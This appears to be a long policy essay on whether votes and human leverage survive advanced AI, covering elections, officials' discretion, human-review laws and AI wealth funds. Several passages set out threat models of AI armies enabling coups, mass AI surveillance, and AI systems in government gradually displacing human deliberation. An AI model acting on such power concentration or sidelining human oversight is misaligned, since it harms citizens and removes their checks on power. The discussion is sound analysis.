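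*Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* finds that protests after elections are more likely, and last longer, when international observers have criticized the vote. But observers presumably criticize the worst elections most, and people might have protested against those anyway.

Of the three explanations, this one depends most on people's ability to harm a ruler, because a signal to resist is useless to people whose resistance does no harm. In September 2000 Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, held a presidential election. The federal election commission claimed that nobody had beaten President Slobodan Milošević outright, but the opposition had its own copies of the local counts. Miners who supplied the coal for about half of Serbia's electricity went on strike. On 5 October a crowd stormed parliament, most of the police stood aside, and Milošević conceded the next day. Belarusians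 had an equally clear signal in August 2020, when President Alexander Lukashenko claimed 80% of the vote. More than 100,000 people marched in Minsk, but strikes at state factories faded, the riot police kept obeying orders, Russia supported Lukashenko, and he stayed in power.

### Voters whom nobody needs

One argument that votes can last without economic or military leverage is that many voters already have little of either. About four in ten Americans aged 16 and over have no job. Pensioners cannot strike, yet politicians work hard to please them. In May 2017 Britain's Conservatives proposed counting the value of old people's houses when deciding who should pay for care at home. Four days later, during the election campaign, Theresa May promised to cap the cost.

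People with severe disabilities usually have even less economic power, but some have recently gained the vote without threatening anybody. In 2018 Spain restored it to about 100,000 people whom courts had declared unfit to use it, most of them with intellectual disabilities or mental illness. In 2019 Germany's constitutional court struck down a similar exclusion that affected more than 80,000 people. Britain, by contrast, denied the vote to people on poor relief until 1918, on the view that people who lived on others' taxes should not help decide how to spend them. Few people defend that view now, but more might if most people lived on payments from the state.

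A vote can even protect people from those they depend on. Until 1958, Chilean landlords could find out how the workers living on their estates had voted. Chile then introduced an effective secret ballot, and Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found that right-wing parties lost the most support in areas with many such workers, even though the workers had gained no economic power.

Rich democracies have also tended to last. Kenworthy notes in *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy* that hardly any country with a GDP above $10,000 per person has lost an established democracy, and Norway stayed democratic through an oil boom. People who already live well may have less to gain by seizing power and more to lose in a fight. If so, AI that made everyone richer could make elections safer, although all of these countries, except perhaps a few very small ones, have also needed their citizens' work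 or taxes.

Habit and belief matter too. Most officials obey election law without calculating what would happen if they didn't, and many would think it wrong to count one citizen's vote for less than another's. In *Professor Przeworski*, an interview published by the European Center for Populism Studies, Przeworski calls the possibility of choosing who governs "an extraordinarily strong value to which people adhere."

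### Whether a vote depends on benevolence

*The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 post on the AI discussion forum LessWrong, imagines that 10,000 people own all the human-level AI and robots. Its title refers to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. In the post's scenario, the owners could trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Strikes would fail because nobody would want the labour, and revolts would fail because robot soldiers would feel no sympathy. A basic income funded by a tax on AI would therefore depend on the owners' benevolence.

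The post grew out of a discussion with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who also appears to have written the main reply. The commenter agrees that human labour will eventually have almost no economic value, but points out that states collect taxes by threatening force rather than relying on companies' goodwill. Voters have formal power over the state. Owners also rely on formal power, since a shareholder has little more than a legal title and the expectation that the police will enforce it. If legal rights fail once their holders cannot fight for them, shareholders should lose their rights along with voters. The commenter doubts that labour's 60% share of income is the main reason American democracy survives. AI could even strengthen formal power, because machines can follow a lawful order exactly, while human officials have discretion.

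The comparison with shareholders is a good reason to doubt that owners will automatically rule. But an owner whose robots accept only his orders doesn't need the police to protect his title. Another participant added that people plotting a coup now have to recruit many others, any of whom might report them, while an AI army would keep the secret. The commenter accepted that AI would make coups easier and that society would lose the threat of revolution as a last check on government, and thought that formal checks might have to become stronger to compensate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whom the machines would obey. Votes could count for more than they do today if the machines obeyed the law, but for very little if they obeyed whoever held the password.

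### Voters with useful relatives

Another objection to the examples of pensioners and disabled people is that most of them have children, siblings or friends who work and pay taxes, and workers expect to grow old themselves. A government that took away pensioners' votes would face opposition from their families. If AI made nearly everyone unnecessary, hardly anybody would have a relative with leverage. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, another LessWrong post, argues more generally that parties, courts and civil society depend on how power is distributed, and that AI could give elites more power while making them less dependent on everyone else.

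Black men in the American South had few influential friends, but they had a constitutional right to vote from 1870, and planters needed their work. Neither protected their votes once the federal government stopped enforcing the right. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896 but only 5,320 in 1900, after a new state constitution imposed literacy and property tests. This is strong evidence against relying on either law alone or being needed at work to protect the vote.

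Former prisoners are another unpopular group with little economic power. In 2018 nearly 65% of Florida's voters supported restoring the vote to most people who had completed sentences for serious crimes, perhaps 1.4 million people. The following year the legislature required them to pay outstanding fines and fees first, which kept hundreds of thousands from voting. They gained the right because voters believed in equality, but they had too little power to stop politicians from narrowing it.

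Whole countries would be a better test, because there the voters' relatives would be no more useful than the voters. The nearest example may be Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people. For decades after independence in 1968, phosphate paid for the government, and foreigners did most of the mining. Citizens paid no income tax until 2014. Parliament nevertheless changed the government many times. In 2014 the government forced out the chief justice and suspended opposition members of parliament, but in 2019 the president lost his seat and left office.

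Nauru is good evidence that elections can last when a government hardly needs its citizens' work or taxes. But it has no army, and its few police are often related to the people they would have to suppress, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a government didn't need people to use force either.

Automation might supply better evidence if it reaches some regions well before others. Researchers could check whether governments become less responsive to places where most people have stopped working but just as many vote. If responsiveness fell while other regions still had jobs, votes would seem to need economic leverage behind them. If it fell only after those jobs went too, that would suggest that working allies had been protecting everyone else, though the finding would come too late to be of much use to the people affected. If it never fell, the case that votes hold without other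 leverage would be much stronger.

### Resistance and surveillance

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual decline, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for treating people as onlookers. In these scenarios, each problem makes the others worse, but nobody organizes to stop the process. Jedlička expects rival political blocs to form, one of people whose living depends on the AI industry and the other of people who have lost their jobs or independence to it. Many of the displaced would be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than workers displaced by earlier machines. They might also blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, and that blame could have more political effect than the actual causes.

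Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people bring about because they expect extremely powerful AI, possibly before it arrives. The timing matters for elections because people who saw the danger early could vote for limits on AI while they still had work and taxes to withhold. Jedlička's critique, published in August 2026, makes a convincing case that passivity would be unusual during such a large change, but it gives less reason to expect resistance to succeed. Jedlička cites the Luddites and the Swing rioters as precedents and accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived.

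AI could also change how well people use their votes. *AI and democracy*, an October essay by the economist Lionel Page (2026), describes a hopeful possibility and a frightening one. In the hopeful one, anyone can ask an AI system whether a politician's claim is true and whether it contradicts what the politician said last year. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to investigate political questions became better at telling true information from false. People who used an ordinary internet search improved about as much, so AI's main advantage may be that it takes less effort.

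AI could also check records that no voter has time to read. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched Rosie, a program that examines the expenses of members of parliament and publishes suspicious claims. In Fearon's terms, tools like this give voters a clearer view of how their rulers behave. Page adds that the AI has to serve the person using it, which requires enough competition and openness to stop a few companies from slanting the answers.

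With AI, a government could monitor every citizen cheaply, without recruiting informers as the Stasi did. It could assign each person an AI agent to read their messages, listen to their conversations and look for early signs of disloyalty. This would undermine the coordination on which Fearon's explanation depends, because people who dare not complain to their friends cannot learn how many others would join them. An election might still reveal that number if the count was honest and people trusted the ballot to be secret.

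Easier repression could also speed up automation. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a state that represents owners of capital. Automation raises the owners' share of income, and the greater inequality makes a successful revolt more likely, so the state has a reason to hold automation back. It can allow more automation if it shares income with workers or represses them. Better surveillance would presumably make repression the more attractive choice, and the state would then have less reason to slow automation that weakens workers.

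### Elections that decide little

A ruler with this much control might not bother to cancel elections. Przeworski argues in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* that a regime is democratic only if people are free to choose and remove their governments. Hong Kong held a legislative election in December 2021, but ordinary voters directly chose only 20 of the 90 members, and a committee vetted every candidate. Turnout was about 30%, compared with 58% in 2016.

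Voters can also replace a government and find that the new one cannot do what they elected it to do. In January 2015, Greeks elected a government that promised to end years of spending cuts, and that July 61% of voters rejected the terms set by Greece's creditors in a referendum. But the country's banks had closed and needed support from the European Central Bank, so about a week later the government accepted terms that were at least as harsh. Although nobody had tampered with either vote, the creditors controlled something Greece could not do without. A country whose ministries and hospitals ran on a foreign company's AI could be in the same position.

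Power could also move to AI systems inside the government. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines systems that steer money and attention towards the most visible crisis. Human discussion looks slow and expensive by comparison, so institutions begin to skip it. Experts in long-term problems leave or move to emergency work, until nobody can properly challenge what the systems recommend. Elections continue, but the winners mostly approve decisions the systems have already made.

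In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to challenge decisions. These estimates come from equations Sahoo chose, not from any observed government, so they are not a useful forecast. Sahoo proposes protecting the budgets of institutions that handle long-term problems and requiring human deliberation on some major decisions, even though both would be inefficient.

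The simulation may be too pessimistic about recovery. When Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, Brussels had handled its trade negotiations for more than 40 years, and Britain had very few experienced negotiators. It created a trade department within weeks, staffed it over the next few years, and brought in a chief negotiator from New Zealand, which had never stopped making its own deals. A government that wanted to take decisions back from AI would also need to find people who still knew how to make them.

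## Officials, judges and laws that require a human decision

A government needs people to carry out its decisions. Officials pay benefits, inspect factories, count votes and arrest suspects, and ministers can't watch most of them at work. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other front-line officials in effect make policy. Their rules are often vague or contradictory and they have more cases than they can handle properly, so they have to decide which rules to apply strictly and who gets extra time.

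### How officials restrain their superiors

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) lists many ways staff limit the people above them. They can resign, refuse an order, tell a journalist about it, or decline to enforce a harsh law in a case that doesn't deserve it. Fisher adds that would-be tyrants have usually had to accept less capable helpers, because the ablest people often refuse to serve them. Obedient AI would give such a leader helpers that are both capable and loyal.

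Joe Biden won Georgia in November 2020 by 11,779 votes. On 2 January 2021 Donald Trump called Brad Raffensperger, the Republican who ran the state's elections, and asked him to "find 11,780 votes". Raffensperger refused. By then officials had counted about five million paper ballots three times, once by hand, so he could hardly have changed the result quietly even if he had wanted to. In Michigan, Republican leaders asked the state's board of canvassers to delay certifying Biden's win. Aaron Van Langevelde, one of the board's two Republicans, voted to certify, saying that the law gave the board no other choice. The other Republican abstained. The party did not nominate Van Langevelde for another term.

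Both men refused to depart from a clear rule. Software built to certify the count would have done the same, unless someone with access had changed its instructions. Raffensperger's superiors in his party could pressure him, but they couldn't directly change what he would decide.

A refusal can also matter when it fails to stop the order. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that evening. But the resignations showed the country that something was badly wrong, and within days Nixon agreed to hand over tapes he had been withholding. A new prosecutor soon took over the case.

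### The harm that discretion does

The same freedom let registrars in the American South fail Black voters on literacy tests that they let white voters pass. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences after the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. She believed she was obeying her conscience. A judge jailed her for five days, and her deputies issued the licences.

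Discretion also makes the outcome of a case depend on who happens to decide it. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami had granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another judge there had granted it to 88%. Discretion can lead to corruption too, because an official who can refuse a permit can demand a bribe to grant it.

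Officials control their own leverage, so it helps the public only when they follow the law or share the public's interests. People who elect a government to change something may find that its own staff obstruct the change. Those voters would be better off with officials who could not refuse orders, at least until a government they feared took office and gave orders to the same officials.

### A state that is too strong or too weak

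Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that AI could push free societies towards despotism or incapacity. They use Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Technology can push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

AI can make a government more despotic by making it practical to enforce every law all the time. Bullock and colleagues give the example of drivers who roll through a stop sign at an empty junction. Police usually ignore this. Tesla's driving software learned the habit from human drivers, and in 2022 American regulators made the company remove it. Legislators wrote many laws expecting officials to overlook small breaches, and some of those laws would be oppressive if machines enforced them without exception.

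AI could also turn ministries into what researchers call system-level bureaucracies, where software decides individual cases and few or no front-line staff remain. Control then passes to the few people who instruct the software, unless someone designs the system to require other people's consent. Bullock and colleagues suggest this may be the most important danger in automating an agency.

A state becomes incapable if everyone else adopts AI faster than its ministries do. People could use AI to build financial structures that no tax inspector can untangle, or to create convincing fake identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than regulators can follow. A government that can't collect taxes or catch fraud loses public support, which weakens it further. Both dangers could occur at once, since a government might be able to track every demonstrator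 but not trace a billionaire's money.

Bullock and colleagues also expect benefits from AI. The US tax agency's older software audits many poor families who claim a particular tax credit, because their returns are simple enough to check automatically. These audits fall especially hard on Black single mothers. Better AI could consider the families' circumstances and understand the complicated returns of the rich. Bullock and colleagues recommend hybrid arrangements in which officials supervise AI. But they argue that once AI does most government tasks better and more cheaply, good government would practically require using it for them. That argument makes the human supervisor look like an expense, which a finance ministry will probably want to cut.

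### What governments have handed over

Software already makes many simple official decisions alone. German law has allowed fully automatic tax assessments since 2017. It also allows other automatic administrative decisions where a statute permits them and the authority has no discretion. Bullock and colleagues examined an inventory of more than 1,000 uses of AI reported by American federal agencies. Most produced data, predictions or advice for staff, and none involved AI agents that handled varied and complex work by themselves. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister named an AI system, Diella, as minister for public procurement, though he remained legally responsible for it.

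Even simple automation can do great damage. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their yearly income by 26, a method later known as Robodebt. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and the agency would demand repayment. The agency raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Human discretion didn't prevent this. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful, and some front-line staff objected, but their superiors kept the scheme going for years.

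Courts have been more cautious. Judges and their staff use AI to transcribe hearings, search case law and draft documents. Some Chinese courts use software that warns judges when their sentences depart from those in similar cases. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes for parties who agree to use it, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases that need no live witnesses. A human arbitrator checks its work and issues the award. No national court system appears to let AI decide contested criminal trials by itself.

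A judge's name on a ruling does not prove that the judge wrote or read it. In October 2025, two American federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft error-filled orders, which their courts issued without checking them properly.

### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone when those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

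An organization could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produced. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. Britain, which had kept the rule after leaving the EU, loosened it in 2025. Organizations there may now automate most important decisions if they tell people and offer human review afterwards. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

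Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that a person can understand their limits, notice when they go wrong, overrule them and switch them off. These systems include many of those that help to decide benefit claims, asylum applications and court cases. The person overseeing them must also be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. If a system identifies someone from a distance, for example by their face, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities are sometimes exempt. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases until December 2027.

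Some rules for courts go further and require a human to make the judgment itself. An Italian law of September 2025 leaves every decision about the meaning of the law, the facts and the evidence to a human judge. China's Supreme People's Court said in guidance issued in December 2022 that AI may assist judges but never decide for them, however advanced it becomes. But Chinese judges answer to the Communist Party, so requiring human judges there does little to make rulings independent.

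### Whether reviewers change anything

In 2014 Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, and did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. The software may often have been right, but the clerks also had little time, and some worried about having to justify a change to their supervisors. Most of them seem to have made the decision in name only. Poland later abandoned the system.

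Experts also tend to follow bad advice. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists judged about 80% of the images correctly when the rating was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 45%.

Reviewers sometimes do reject bad recommendations. A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used software to estimate the risk to each child, and for a time a fault made the software show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They had other information about each family and were used to making the judgement themselves.

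Overruling a machine doesn't always improve the decision. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release a defendant before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and the other 10% did better. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them. He warned that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system look safe.

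An invented example shows how these results fit together. A system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong.

| Reviewer | Mistakes corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Has time and good information | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Overrules often and badly | 20 | 40 | 70 |

Studies of human review mostly measure how well people catch honest mistakes, which is a poor guide to how they would respond to an abuse of power. If accuracy is all that matters, the reviewer in the last row should be removed. But suppose a minister secretly tells the system to reject every claim from a district that voted for the opposition. The reviewer who approves everything would let this through, while the one who overrules often might stop it or tell a newspaper.

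A reviewer who could recognize such an abuse would still need practice at deciding cases, and automation can take that away. A 2025 study of Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, found that they detected precancerous growths in 28% of patients before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22% when they worked without it afterwards. Officials could keep up their skills by deciding a random share of cases without seeing the machine's answer. This would also show how often their decisions differ from the machine's.

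### The firemen who had no fire

American railroads kept a required job for decades after machines had made it unnecessary. The fireman on a steam locomotive fed the fire and watched the boiler, but a diesel has neither. When the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad bought its first diesels, it put a single engineer in each, according to Time magazine. It replaced the second man with a "dead man's control", which stopped the train if the engineer's hand left the throttle.

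In February 1937 the railroads and the firemen's union signed a national agreement. It required a fireman on every passenger train and on freight and yard diesels weighing more than 90,000 pounds, according to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a presidential panel that investigated the dispute. The requirement cost the railroads little at the time because they had very few diesels, but it made lighter engines attractive. In 1947 the union held a strike ballot on the Pennsylvania Railroad, partly over three yard diesels that ran without firemen. Emergency Board No. 61 recorded that these engines put 88,000 pounds on their driving wheels.

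Diesels had replaced nearly all steam engines by the end of the 1950s, so an agreement written for a few unusual trains now covered most of the industry. In 1956 the railroads asked to end it, but they dropped the request in return for three years without wage demands. They tried again in 1959. A presidential commission largely took their side in 1962, and Time's *An End to Featherbedding* reported that the commission wanted to eliminate the jobs of 40,000 firemen and other unneeded workers. The unions rejected the commission's report and President Kennedy's offer to have a Supreme Court justice settle the matter.

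With a national strike approaching, Congress imposed binding arbitration in August 1963. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963), it had never done so before in a peacetime labour dispute. The arbitrators thought firemen did useful work, but they did not think freight and yard trains generally needed them, partly because a brakeman usually rode in the cab of a freight train too. According to the National Mediation Board (1964), their ruling let each railroad list the crews it thought needed no fireman, and let the union keep firemen on up to 10% of those crews. The ruling also gave firemen who lost their positions severance pay or other protection, depending on how long they had served.

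The award removed 18,000 jobs, but it lasted only two years, and in 1965 the union asked for most of the jobs back. The railroads calculated that restoring them would bring the yearly cost of firemen to $412 million, about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income in 1969. Lawsuits over the award continued. In July 1970 the union struck three railroads, the companies threatened to shut down all the others, and President Nixon appointed Emergency Board No. 177.

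The board agreed with every earlier neutral panel that freight and yard diesels rarely needed firemen. It noted that imposed solutions had failed and recommended a plan that the two sides had nearly settled on themselves. Railroads would hire no new firemen, but those already employed would keep their jobs until they retired or moved up. A new job would combine the work of firemen and brakemen. This was possible because the two groups' unions had merged in 1969, so they no longer had to fight over who kept the work. The railroads and the union reached a final agreement along these lines in 1972. A training agreement published by SMART Union, the merged union's successor, committed railroads to promoting firemen to engineer faster.

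The fireman's job survived for 35 years mainly because firemen could help stop the trains by striking, even though the trains could run without them. Some states also had "full-crew" laws that fixed the number of workers on a train, though California's voters repealed theirs in 1964. The job ended partly because of its cost, while trucks, barges and pipelines were taking the railroads' business, and partly because the final agreement asked so little of the firemen who voted on it. As on the west coast docks in 1960, the people who lost most were those the employers would have hired later.

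Required human roles in government could last in the same way if the people who hold them, or their allies, can make the roles hard to remove. But a strike by benefit reviewers would have little effect if the ministry's software kept paying claims. A government may also be keener to remove officials than the railroads were to remove firemen, because officials can refuse to do what it wants. On the other hand, the public has more reason to defend judges than it had to defend firemen, because anyone might one day need a judge who can rule against the government.

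### Rivals without the rule

A country that insists on human decisions may fall behind one that doesn't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state's economic competitiveness could come to depend on its ability to automate labour. The history of bronze and iron weapons in MacInnes and colleagues' *Anarchy as Architect* suggests that such pressure can override what a country's people prefer. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over the past 200 years, countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more states, which made competition stronger.

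Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's role as mostly stopgaps. The more valuable the AI that a rule forbids, the more firms and officials gain by evading the rule. If only some countries adopt such rules, the strongest economies could end up in the countries where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues still think the rules may be worth having while people look for something more durable.

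This objection is stronger if a rule slows a country's growth every year than if it causes a one-time loss. If human judges made a country 0.5% poorer than its rival, it would stay 0.5% behind. But if requiring human roles throughout the economy cut its growth from 3% a year to 2%, a rival still growing at 3% would be about 34% richer after 30 years. America's federal courts account for only about 0.1% of federal spending. A country could therefore afford to keep people in charge of a limited set of decisions that restrain those in power, such as convicting a defendant or certifying an election, while letting machines plan delivery routes and process routine claims.

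Even this limited set might become expensive if AI multiplied the number of disputes while judges worked no faster. Costs can also put pressure on a human role when there is no foreign rival. In December 2025, with nearly 80,000 cases waiting in the Crown Court, the British government proposed ending jury trials in England and Wales for many offences likely to bring a sentence of three years or less.

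Competition between countries can favor governments that accept restraints. Investors may prefer a country whose judges can rule against a minister, much as lenders trusted England's government more after the 1688 revolution limited the Crown's power. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* finds that competition between states speeds up centralization only where rulers already have reasons to prefer direct rule. If the same holds for governments' use of AI, rivalry would be most dangerous in countries whose leaders already want fewer officials who can refuse orders.

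A law can remove much of the competitive disadvantage of safeguards within a single market by binding everyone who sells there. The AI Act covers foreign companies that supply systems to Europeans, so a European firm does not lose customers at home to a rival that skipped the safeguards. It can still lose customers abroad, and the Act does not govern how other governments run their ministries.

Inspectors enforcing an agreement between governments would have to check more than whether a person was present. They would need to know how long reviewers spent on each case, what evidence they saw, how often they overruled the machine, whether their decisions took effect, and what happened to the careers of those who disagreed. Inspectors could also insert cases with deliberate errors. If reviewers who do their job catch half of such errors, their chance of missing 20 in a row is about one in a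 million, so a department that missed all 20 would almost certainly be approving cases without checking them.

A government that wanted to cheat could warn its reviewers about the test cases, or show inspectors a well-staffed office while software elsewhere made the real decisions. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but software leaves much less to count, and few governments would let a rival read their police and tax files. An agreement about courts would be easier to check, because trials are often public and defendants and their lawyers can report whether a judge listened to them. Secret decisions about surveillance or detention would be the hardest to verify, and a government also gains most in those areas by removing people who might object.

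## Giving people new income, assets or rights they can withhold

Laws that require a human decision keep people working in an institution even when machines could do their jobs. Other proposals let machines take over the work and give people something else that a government or company needs, such as taxable income, company shares or control of computer chips. Whether this gives people leverage depends on what they could withhold, who needs it, and who could take it away from them.

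### Paying out oil money and taxing it back

Nigeria earned about $350 billion from oil between 1965 and 2000, yet the average Nigerian was no richer in 2000 than in 1970. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian (2003), in *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse*, blamed waste and corruption. They proposed that the government divide the oil revenue equally among the population, so that it would have to raise taxes to pay for its spending. Moss, Lambert and Majerowicz (2015) developed the idea in *Oil to Cash*, proposing regular, public payments to every citizen, which the government would tax like any other income. People who had seen the money in their own accounts would have more reason to ask what happened to the part the government took back.

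A hypothetical country has 10 million adults and earns $10 billion a year from oil. Its government pays each adult $1,000 a year and collects $600 of it in tax. Then 30% of adults refuse to pay the tax in protest at a new policy.

| Arrangement | Government's income in a normal year | Government's income during the boycott |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the oil money | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| It pays out $1,000 each and collects the tax afterwards | $6 billion | $4.2 billion |
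| It deducts the tax before paying | $6 billion | $6 billion |

The boycott costs the government $1.8 billion only if people receive the full $1,000 and pay the tax themselves. A finance ministry would probably prefer to deduct the tax in advance, because that is cheaper and prevents evasion, but people would then have nothing to withhold.

The government could also respond by stopping the payments and keeping all the oil money. If it pays out *D* in total, is owed *T* in tax, and a share *r* of people refuse to pay, then

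*gain from stopping the payments = D − (1 − r) × T*.

That is $4 billion in a normal year and $5.8 billion during the boycott. If the lost votes, court cases and unrest from stopping the payments would hurt the government as much as losing $5 billion, the payments are safe in a normal year but not during the boycott, when people are using them as leverage. The government still has the oil if it stops a dividend, whereas it would lose whatever people produced if it stopped them from working. Money from the state therefore gives people as much leverage as earned money only if voters, courts or the threat of revolt deter the government from cutting them off.

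A government can also let the payments lose their value. In December 2010 Iran cut its fuel and bread subsidies and began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month, then worth around $45. The amount stayed the same for years, and by 2019 it was worth less than $5.

The payments might still make people watch their government more closely. Martin's games in Uganda suggest that people punish leaders partly because they hate losing money, and people soon feel that a gift belongs to them. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just received a mug wanted about twice as much to give it up as other students would pay for one. But people seem to guard earned money more carefully. In 2002, Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren asked people to divide a sum with a stranger. Most people who had been given the money shared some of it, while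 most who had earned it by answering test questions kept it all.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has tried half of this scheme, by paying residents an income that it does not tax. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a Permanent Fund, and politicians cannot spend the fund's principal. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. Only the federal government taxes the dividend, because Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980.

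The dividend quickly became very popular. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings for other spending, and 83% said no. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend in 2016 to $1,022, about half what the legal formula would have produced. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that legislators had to approve the dividend annually, like other spending. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends. When he made deep cuts elsewhere, including to the state university, opponents started a campaign to remove him, and he reversed some of the cuts. Legislators have mostly paid less than the formula requires.

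By 2026 Alaska's fund held over $89 billion, according to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of a bill in Congress. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, while the old formula would have produced roughly $3,800. The constitution protects the fund's principal, which has survived, but the dividend depends on ordinary legislation, and it shrank once legislators wanted the money for something else. Alaskans have been able to defend the dividend only by voting and suing, because the state doesn't tax it and they have nothing to withhold.

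### Shares in AI companies

The bill that the summary describes, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would create a much larger fund. Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would have to give the public half of their shares as a one-time tax. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his Senate office estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year, or $350 billion, could give everyone in America more than $1,000. Those payments would use almost all of the $350 billion, leaving very little for the health care, education and housing that Sanders also wants the fund to support.

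Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, but found support for the general idea in both parties and in the industry. President Trump suggested that Americans would like AI better if they shared in its success, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reports that OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund whose returns could go directly to citizens. However, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory".

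Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) separates two arguments for Sanders's fund, that it would give the public some control over AI companies and that it would give them some of the money. A fund could do one without the other. People who only receive a payment have nothing to withhold from an AI company. They may not even get the payment. Fortune (2026) points out that income from shares the US government already owns goes back to the government with no set use. If ministers could spend AI income the same way, they would be in much the same position as the rulers of an oil state.

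Sanders's bill would give the public votes in the companies, but a seven-member commission would cast them. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No party could have more than four seats, and some seats would go to people who represent labour or know about AI safety. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, but it could not force one through alone. Citizens could influence the commission only indirectly, by electing the president and Congress. A president might also try to dismiss members, as Trump did with two Federal Trade Commission members in 2025.

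The payments could gradually reduce the public's control. Many fast-growing companies pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay out 5% of its value a year. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. The payments would also give citizens a reason to oppose the commission whenever it blocked a dangerous but profitable product.

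Sweden's experience suggests that owners will fight hard to keep control. In the 1970s the trade-union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies give a fifth of their profits each year, as new shares, to funds controlled by unions. The funds would eventually have owned most of Swedish industry. Around 75,000 people marched against the plan in Stockholm in October 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version that December, and a new government abolished the funds after the 1991 election.

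Individuals could instead own the shares and vote them personally. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold theirs for a few dollars, and managers and a few rich investors ended up with most of the control. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from raising money when they needed it.

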